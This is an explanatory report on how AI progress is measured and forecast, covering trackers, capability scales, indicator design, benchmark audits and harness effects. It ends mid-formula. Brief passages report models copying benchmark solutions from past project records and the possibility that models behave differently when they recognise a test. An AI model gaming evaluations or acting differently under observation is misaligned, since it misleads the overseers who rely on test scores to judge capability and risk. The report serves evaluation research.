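# Measuring and forecasting AI progress across many domains, and using the results to manage risk

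## What tracking AI progress means, and who does it now

Tracking AI progress means measuring what AI systems can do, repeating the measurements as new systems appear, and using the results to forecast what later systems will be able to do and how that will affect society. Universities, non-profit research groups, governments, international bodies and AI companies all do some of this work. The people who use the results often have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

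An AI model is a trained program that makes predictions or generates text, images or decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, which also include the parts people need to use the models, such as an interface or a content filter. An AI agent plans how to reach a goal, carries out tasks with many steps and acts on its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. For example, it may create files or hand work to other agents.

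A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so every model eventually loses the label. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It is easier to measure than capability, and policymakers sometimes use it as a stand-in for risk. But a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

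### Measuring, monitoring and forecasting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, appeared in 2020 and tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on it that year, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. GPT-3's score is a measurement of one system on one test at one date. Monitoring tracks such scores over time, and GPT-4's 86.4 percent in 2023 adds a second point to the series. A forecast is a claim about a result nobody has obtained yet, such as that some system will pass 90 percent by 2025.

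To forecast from the series, someone has to assume how it continues. A straight line through the two scores rises by about 14.5 points a year and passes 100 percent in 2024, which is impossible for a test score. Many frontier models instead scored in the high 80s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models largely drafted this review, under human direction, for the policy research organisation RAND. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. The straight-line forecast was wrong even though both measurements were sound, and no one could tell from the later scores whether progress had slowed or the scores were just too close to the maximum to reflect it.

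### Capability, deployment and social effect

A benchmark score is evidence about capability, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. Deployment is how much people use the system. Social effect is how that use changes wages, output, crime or national security. Sarma and colleagues treat these as three stages and note that the first may occur entirely inside the company that developed the system.

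ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, shows that the stages are only loosely connected. Models that could write fluent text had existed since at least GPT-3, but without a mass audience. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while the underlying capability changed far less. The economic effect lagged behind both. Research on the Danish labour market found minimal macroeconomic impact through early 2024, by which time GPT-4 had raised capability further. Social effect can also change on its own. If firms reorganise their work around a tool they have had for years, output may rise while the tool and its number of users stay the same. The electrification of American factories followed a similar course, with sector-wide productivity gains arriving two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the delay may be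 different for AI.

Deployment also differs greatly between places that could in principle use the same models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They say that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Some disputes about the future of AI arise because people have different stages in mind. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation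 of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time deployment would take, but some probably comes from the wording of the questions, which strongly affects the results of such surveys.

Which stage to watch depends on the decision. A capability that helps attack computer networks can do damage before many people have access to it, so security measures need to respond to capability results. Education and labour policy can wait for evidence from the economy, at least where the effects arrive slowly enough to observe.

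### From a research agenda to government monitoring

Researchers have been forecasting AI since the early years of the field, mostly with poor results. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig were an exception. Their 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. They had a widely accepted metric and thirty years of data, whereas forecasters of general machine intelligence had no comparable metric. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) use the chess case to argue that better-specified targets might make AI more predictable, and they set out what they believed to be the first research agenda for the subject.

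They collected its questions from experts with a version of the Delphi technique, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of all the answers and then respond again. They invited 32 people with experience in fields such as economics and technological or AI forecasting. Fifteen answered four open questions on topics such as what researchers should prioritise and which methods they should use. Four facilitators merged the replies into one list, and 12 of the 15 participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and again for feasibility.

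Participants rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62), followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54) and which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions (4.48). The average question scored 3.83. The order of the top three means little, because participants could skip items and only eight rated the first question. With a standard deviation of 0.74, its standard error is about 0.74/√8 = 0.26, nearly twice the 0.14 gap between first and third place. The subject of the top three is more informative than their order. All three concern whether forecasts are correct and useful, and they ranked above better modelling techniques. This result may partly reflect who took part, since five of the 15 experts who replied had not published on the topic but had worked on building forecasting platforms, whereas all 17 who did not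 reply had published on it.

The panel rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be at 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility. A general discipline for measuring AI, comparable to psychometrics in human mental testing, scored 3.00, near the bottom. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe validation as both the most important and the most feasible question, but in their table it scored 3.84 for feasibility, below the 4.31 for how to aggregate and report metrics. The question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" has no score because the facilitators accidentally left it off the scoring sheet.

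That agenda mainly set tasks for researchers. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments should monitor AI development themselves. Reuel and colleagues later called this kind of work "ecosystem monitoring", which includes clarifying risks, predicting future developments and their effects, assessing environmental impact, and mapping the supply chain from chips and data to finished products. They recommend that government bodies such as AI safety institutes do such research in-house as well as testing models. The unsolved problems they list include checking how accurate past extrapolations have been, which is close to the question the 2020 panel ranked first.

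### The main trackers today

Several organisations now publish regular evidence on AI progress, though some produce more of it themselves than others. Epoch AI and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) are non-profits that collect or generate technical data. The Forecasting Research Institute, also a non-profit, asks experts and practised forecasters for probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models. In December 2025 it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of evaluations. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, summarises existing research without recommending policies. More than 100 experts contribute to it. The UK government commissioned the report and AISI houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report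 Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

| Tracker | What it measures | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Research output, benchmark results, investment, jobs, policy and public opinion, mostly from other sources | Yearly | Stanford University and outside sponsors |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, chips, data and benchmark scores, with an index that combines many benchmarks | Continuously updated databases | Grants and commissioned work |
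| METR | The length of task that AI agents can complete, and other tests of autonomy | As new frontier models appear | Donations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities relevant to security, and the strength of safeguards | Continuous testing; first trends report in December 2025 | UK government |
| OECD | AI incidents, investment and policy, with indicators that compare AI with human abilities | Incidents continuously; other series at varying intervals | Mainly member governments |
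| International AI Safety Report | Published evidence on capabilities, risks and risk management | Yearly, with shorter updates in October and November 2025 | UK government |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert and forecaster probabilities for AI capabilities, adoption and effects | Repeated survey rounds; first panel results in November 2025 | Grants |
| AI laboratories' own reports | Companies' tests of their own models, and their safety frameworks | Usually with major model releases | The companies themselves |

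AI advances too quickly for annual reports to track it well. Nine months after the first edition of their annual report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) acknowledged this in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* and issued an update instead of waiting for the second edition. In November and December 2025, four laboratories released major models within 25 days, and each model briefly took top positions on capability benchmarks, but a yearly report can record only the standings at the end of such a sequence.

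Another difficulty is that some trackers take money from the companies whose products they measure. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Outsiders therefore had less reason to trust the score, though the arrangement does not show that it was wrong. Scores that companies report themselves also warrant caution. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which third-party evaluations often produced substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

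### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the infrastructure for forecasting AI is immature. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the paper's text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team directed the work, revised the drafts and checked the citations, and in doing so found wrong publication years, overstated claims and references to papers that did not exist. The team takes responsibility for any remaining errors and describes the paper as a synthesis of public literature, not a systematic review. The paper's assessment of the field is therefore best read alongside the original studies. It identifies four things that the field lacks.

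Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this requires a stock of resolved forecasts. The RAND team, writing in early 2026, judged that AGI had not arrived, so there was no arrival date against which to score anyone. A good record on short, precise questions offers only limited reassurance, because skill at those may not transfer to longer, vaguer ones. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Forecasts of intermediate milestones would at least resolve sooner.

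The field also lacks benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming. MMLU became saturated and lost much of its value within about three years. When researchers hid one of the answer options in its questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time, which raised the suspicion that the model had seen the test during training. Replacing questions every month and strictly controlling access to unpublished ones would help, but both require ongoing funding.

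Continuous, real-time insight into what models can do is also missing. A central question is how much AI systems already speed up AI research, and AI companies hold the most informative data on it. A company may hesitate to share these data on its own for fear of helping competitors or inviting regulation, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that industry coordination or government-run agreements may be necessary.

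The last gap is independent validation of the mathematical models that shape expectations about AI progress. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which compared the computing power available for training AI with estimates based on the human brain and gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. Later analyses using similar models with newer trend data gave central estimates around 2030. Critics have examined the report's assumptions, some of which are uncertain by orders of magnitude, but nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results of the influential models, look for coding errors or test how far the dates move under other assumptions. In weather forecasting and macroeconomics, competing research groups have refined their models in these ways for decades, while AI forecasting still relies on a few models, most of them built by a single person or team.

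## Choosing what to track

No programme can test everything an AI system might do, so the programme's designers have to choose which capabilities to track. They can list human abilities and measure how much of each one AI can reproduce, or list possible harms and work out which capabilities each would require. The choice affects which changes they notice. For example, a rapid gain in hacking skill is easy to see on a list of harms but may not change any rating on a list of human abilities.

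### Starting from human abilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators divide human ability into nine domains and rate AI on a five-level scale in each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD chose abilities over work tasks because a modern economy contains thousands of tasks, most of which draw on several abilities. Human abilities also change little over time, which keeps the scales stable as AI advances.

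| Domain | Level, November 2024 | Systems behind the rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models | Many benchmarks |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Analysis of example systems; few benchmarks |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and logic programs | AI benchmarks and human tests |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Example systems; no comprehensive benchmark |
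| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Three existing benchmarks, with questions graded by difficulty |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | A sample of 120 applications |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks, mostly easy |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots | Literature, workshops and interviews |

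A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales. They would have preferred formal tests that both people and AI systems take, but few domains have them, so they used whatever evidence existed and filled the gaps with expert judgement. For vision, they drew 120 applications from a database of more than 600. OECD experts found that half of these performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. They settled on level 3 as the highest level with robust performance.

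The OECD gives two different rules for awarding a level. In one chapter, a system must reliably have most aspects of the capability described at that level, and in another, AI must be able to simulate all aspects up to that level. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, received level 3 for language even though they cannot learn as they go and they hallucinate (present false information as fact), because they meet most of the other requirements. Under the rule that requires all aspects, they would probably get level 2.

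Each rating also reflects the best system in that domain. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself board games, while language models typically perform at level 2. Reading the nine ratings as a profile of ChatGPT would therefore overstate its creativity.

The OECD calls the indicators a beta version because it expects to revise them. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The experts also disagreed about how hard some problems are. The knowledge scale places the end of hallucination at level 5, while the metacognition scale places AI's ability to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. All the ratings are 2 or 3 partly because the experts assigned past achievements to the lower levels and unsolved problems to the upper ones. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but no new ratings seem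 to have appeared, so the published ones leave out almost two years of progress.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also starts from human abilities but scores one model at a time. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by how people's results on many tests vary together. A model can earn up to 10 points in each of ten domains: speed, visual processing, auditory processing, mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, and long-term memory retrieval. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for memory storage, the ability to retain new information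 from recent experience.

The definition leaves out physical work, which the OECD includes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that the psychological model the definition adapts lists 16 broad abilities, and that the definition drops six physical or sensory ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with a precise human reference group but objects that it does not state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough to meet it. As a result, two testers could give the same model different scores if they provide different amounts of help.

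Ability ratings are most useful for broad questions about things that change slowly. In May 2026 the OECD compared its ratings of AI with the requirements of different occupations. AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and fell furthest short in jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. An education ministry can use this kind of result even if it is approximate.

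### Starting from harms

A list of harms leads to narrower tests. Analysts write down the steps that lead to each harm, identify the ones where AI could help and test those. Someone attacking a computer network, for instance, has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, move through the network to valuable systems and avoid detection, and each step suggests a test. Risk models, which a later section covers, add probabilities to these chains of steps. AI companies' safety thresholds often concern the same capabilities.

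The right measurement depends on the harm. Building a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory work as well as knowledge, so a biology quiz is a poor measure of the danger. A better measure is uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. Researchers can estimate it with harmless laboratory tasks. To measure persuasion, they can record people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model. Automated AI research involves writing code, running experiments and deciding which experiments are worth running. MLE-bench tests part of this with machine-learning competition problems. The best success rate on it rose from about 17 percent in 2024 to 64.4 percent in early 2026, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. But competition problems come with a defined goal, so these scores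 are weak evidence of whether a model can choose good experiments.

Harm-based tests cover only the harms that someone has thought of. They can also miss general abilities, such as planning over many steps, that would make several harms easier. Changes in the demand for skills tend to be left out because they involve no attacker and no obvious chain of steps, though they may affect far more people than any single attack.

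The ability-based division has the opposite weakness. Neither the OECD nor Hendrycks and colleagues has a domain for cyber attack. Stanford HAI reports that the best success rate on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level security tasks, rose from 15 percent in 2024 to 93 percent in early 2026. On the OECD's scales, that rise would count as a small part of problem solving at most. The scales also end at human level, so they cannot show when a system exceeds it. It makes sense to use both divisions, with broad ability ratings to catch surprises and a few detailed indicators for harms that someone has to make a decision about.

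### Why one average misleads

A single score for all domains doesn't show how a system's abilities vary between them. GPT-5's total of 57 would be the same if it had scored 5.7 in every domain, but that would be a very different system. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage. It earns nine points for speed even though it cannot retain anything from one session to the next.

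Other averages also have problems. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide the 30-point improvement between them. The OECD's nine levels average about 2.4, but that average has no clear meaning because the levels are only ranks. A step from 2 to 3 in language may not be as large as the same step in manipulation.

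Stanford HAI's report shows how uneven progress has been. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the 4.5-hour time limit, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, which asks 720 questions about 180 analogue clock designs, the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 High, answered 50.6 percent correctly, compared with about 90 percent for people. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, while the median human error was three minutes. Because the Olympiad and clock scores come from different models, they show unevenness in the field's best results, not in one system's abilities.

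The gap is even wider for physical tasks. On RLBench, which tests 18 short manipulation tasks in a controlled simulation, the best method succeeded 89.4 percent of the time. BEHAVIOR-1K has longer activities, chosen by asking people what they wanted robots to do at home. The winning team in its 2025 challenge fully completed only 12.4 percent of the tasks. The report's highlights call these "real household tasks", but the homes were also simulated. The olympiad, clock and household results average about 49 percent, which would not help a health ministry decide whether to plan for home-care robots.

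### What makes a useful indicator

An indicator is a measurement that a programme repeats and reports. Each indicator should inform a decision. If nobody can name an action that a higher or lower result would change, the money is better spent elsewhere.

A measure should also be repeatable, so that a change in the result reflects a change in the systems. One chart in Stanford HAI's report puts performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, at close to 100 percent in 2025. Another shows a top score of 76.8 percent in February 2026. The first chart expresses scores as a percentage of a human baseline, while the second shows the share of problems solved when every model uses the same agent software. Combining the two figures into a series would therefore show a false decline.

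Developers have reasons to seek high scores, so an indicator should be hard to game. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a public leaderboard, which Meta disputed. Keeping tasks unpublished reduces this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

An indicator also has to remain sensitive to progress for about two years, so that people have time to see a trend and act on it. Cybench is already close to saturation, with a score of 93 percent and roughly three of its 40 tasks unsolved. Even a test with a starting score of 15 percent may saturate too soon. A measure without a fixed maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, stays useful for longer if testers can keep adding harder tasks.

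Cost limits what a programme can track. An affordable test that it can run after every major release is often more useful than a better test that it can pay for only once.

### An indicator sheet for cyber attack

A one-page sheet forces the designers to settle these points before they start testing. An illustrative version for the cyber domain might look like this:

| Entry | Cyber indicator |
|---|---|
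| Quantity | Time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the best available model completes half the time |
| Task source | 160 unpublished tasks in four groups of 40, which take a professional about 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours; Cybench as a public check |
| Baseline | Measured times of security professionals with the same tools but no AI |
| Frequency | Every major model release, and at least every three months |
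| Owner | A government body with secure premises and early access to models, such as the UK AI Security Institute |
| Decision served | Whether to restrict access to a model's cyber capabilities, and whether to tell operators of essential services to speed up security repairs |

Suppose each group has 40 tasks, and a model solves 24 of the 16-hour tasks (60 percent) and 14 of the 64-hour tasks (35 percent). The 50 percent point is 10/25, or 0.4, of the way from the first rate to the second. Because task length quadruples between the groups, the estimated time horizon is 16 × 4^0.4, or about 28 hours. The standard error of each success rate is about √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 8 percentage points. The horizon would be about 18 hours if both true rates were 8 points lower, and about 43 hours if both were 8 points higher. The owner should therefore publish a range, and nobody should restrict a model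 because the estimate rose from 28 to 30 hours.

For the baseline, one professional attempt at each task would take 40 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 3,400 hours and cost $340,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. The 64-hour tasks account for three quarters of that. Cybench avoids this expense by using "first solve times" from hacking competitions, which range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. But these are the times of the first team to solve each task, so they understate how long a typical professional would need.

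The indicator would still miss part of the harm. Cybench uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The contestants know that a weakness exists and usually face no defenders. The unpublished tasks should therefore include networks where someone is watching for intruders, although such tasks are slower to build and harder to score.

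### Domains with thin coverage

Judgement is hard to test when the outcome takes months or years to appear, as with a choice of business strategy or research direction. Luck also affects each outcome, so testers need many cases. At the usual statistical standards, they need nearly 200 independent yes-or-no decisions to show that an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time does better than a coin toss. Experts can grade the reasoning sooner, but they may disagree, and their time is expensive. METR's judgement tasks, which a later section describes, are one attempt to test judgement despite these problems. Judgement also matters for AI's effect on the economy. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that AI raised productivity by 14 to 26 percent in customer support and software development, but that the effects were weaker or even negative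 for tasks that need more judgement.

Tests of social interaction need people, often over many meetings, because much of the skill is remembering others and adapting to them. People are also unreliable judges because, as the OECD experts note, they tend to believe AI systems are socially responsive even when they are not. τ-bench, which has AI agents handle retail and airline customers, avoids human judges by checking whether the agent left the right entries in a database. This makes scoring cheap and repeatable, but an agent could pass without noticing that the customer was upset.

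Testing physical work requires robots, space and staff to reset the scene after each attempt. Results are hard to compare because laboratories use different hardware, real surroundings vary, and a robot can often do a task correctly in several ways. Simulation is cheaper but doesn't show how well a robot would do in a real kitchen. For manipulation, the OECD's experts found no benchmark that comprehensively covers levels 4 and 5, where typical tasks include unloading a dishwasher and helping someone dress. The OECD planned to hold a workshop in 2026 to decide where new tests would help most, and to begin developing them in 2027. It also planned monthly expert surveys, starting in 2026, on capabilities that public benchmarks do not assess.

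## Building and running tests that can be trusted

The tasks, the human baseline, the software around the model and the marking rule all affect a test score, so a fault in any of them can look like a change in what AI can do. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI audited three prominent tests of coding and mathematics and found serious faults in each. By then, companies had been reporting scores on these tests for months.

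### Writing tasks and checking that people can solve them

Test designers can write new tasks or adapt work that people have already done. SWE-bench (2023) adapts real bug fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. After the model changes the code, automated tests hidden from the model check whether the bug is gone and whether anything else has broken.

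Those tests come from the original repair, so some of them require details that the description leaves out. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws that the review had missed in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three faults, but the description mentions only one.

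There are about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the full set. If nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Anyone tracking progress who took 100 percent as the maximum would have concluded that progress in coding was slowing, when models may have been close to the real maximum.

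The best protection is to give each task to people who know only what the model will know. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs puzzle tests for AI, does this with members of the public. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task in its ARC-AGI-2 test, and at least two people solved each task in the final set. A programmer given only the SWE-bench description would probably have exposed the "get_annotation" fault. But this check is harder to run on long software tasks, which may take a professional weeks, than on short puzzles.

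### Human baselines

METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to find the time. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. If people would take half as long as METR estimated, a model's measured time horizon at that length would be about double its true value, and the error could not be detected from the model's results.

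Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR did measure are a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a stronger objection to the level of the estimates than to the trend, because METR uses the same human times for every model, so a uniformly fast or slow sample shifts all the results together.

The statistic used for the human baseline also matters. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of small games without instructions, and models score well by finishing in few actions. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. For each level, ARC Prize set the human baseline at the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize states that humans can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public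 set. Both can be right, because a game counts as solvable even if many players fail. But a tracker that defines "human level" as 100 percent will show AI reaching it later than one that uses the average player's score.

### Contamination and held-out tasks

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions or answers during training. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their original fixes. Gemini reproduced the exact code change from only a task's identification number.

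GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and it correctly recalled the software version that introduced the feature. These 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Anyone tracking progress who ignored contamination could therefore have mistaken memorization for skill. Because faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, adding a fixed amount can't correct the result.

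The usual defence is a held-out set of questions that the testers never publish. ARC Prize reports a record score only if it was achieved on tasks that ARC Prize keeps private or semi-private. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath and normally tests models on the rest, although OpenAI has exclusive access to some of them. To test a commercial model, testers also usually have to send the questions to the company's servers, so the questions are not completely secret.

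### Tools, computing budget and the harness

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools and computing budget. Much of it happens in the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, stores its earlier work and carries out its actions. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets a model run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each and use at most a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. These limits can affect the result, since a model that runs out of tokens scores zero on a problem it might have solved with more.

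When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores for it on the same day. Under the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, Astra can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

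| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that suggests why. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth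 as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize has since decided to report both kinds of result.

A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, a gap of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, a caveat TNW had itself left out when it published the comparison. Under the same harness the gap was 55 points, and the other 37 came from changing the harness. But a tracker who looked only at the Standard result would have wrongly concluded that Astra was still far from mastering the games. A programme that compares companies needs a common harness, while one that warns of dangerous capabilities needs the best result anyone can obtain. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score provides less assurance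 that a capability is absent.

Even a routine software change can affect results. METR ran the same tasks on its old and new testing systems and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 122 minutes on the old system and 164 on the new one. Most differences were within the noise, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old system. Before testing other models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked that it could reproduce a score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware, since slow or overloaded machines can make a correct program fail.

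### Grading and auditing

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined these and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the test. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. Its author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

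The best model passed 80.3 percent of the 731 tasks, or 587. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes, and the engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Cheating is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. METR's results also depend on how it scores cheating, which the next section covers.

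A tracker that took the scores at face value would have shown AI going from failing most of these coding tasks to completing four in five within eight months. Some of that rise was probably real, because even if every broken task went from a fail to a pass, the other tasks would still account for about 23 of the 57 points.

Tests written by experts still need to be audited. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which means 42 percent had contained errors. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the marketing agency Digital Applied, all scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly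 the same.

The errors would therefore have mattered little to someone who used FrontierMath only to choose the best model, but they would have led someone tracking progress to underestimate it, because wrong answer keys lower a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's. Suppose a third of the keys are wrong. A model that can solve 9 percent of the problems would score 6 percent, and one that can solve 90 percent would score 60, so a true gain of 81 points would look like 54. Anyone who then joined scores from the old and new versions into one series would also have reported a jump in June 2026 that was not caused by better models.

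Auditors should sample tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find faults that lower scores and miss faults that raise them.

### Repeated runs and sampling error

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different set of tasks would have produced a different score. Both kinds of chance matter most for long tasks, because there are so few of them. Suppose a model solves three of five. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates:

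(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

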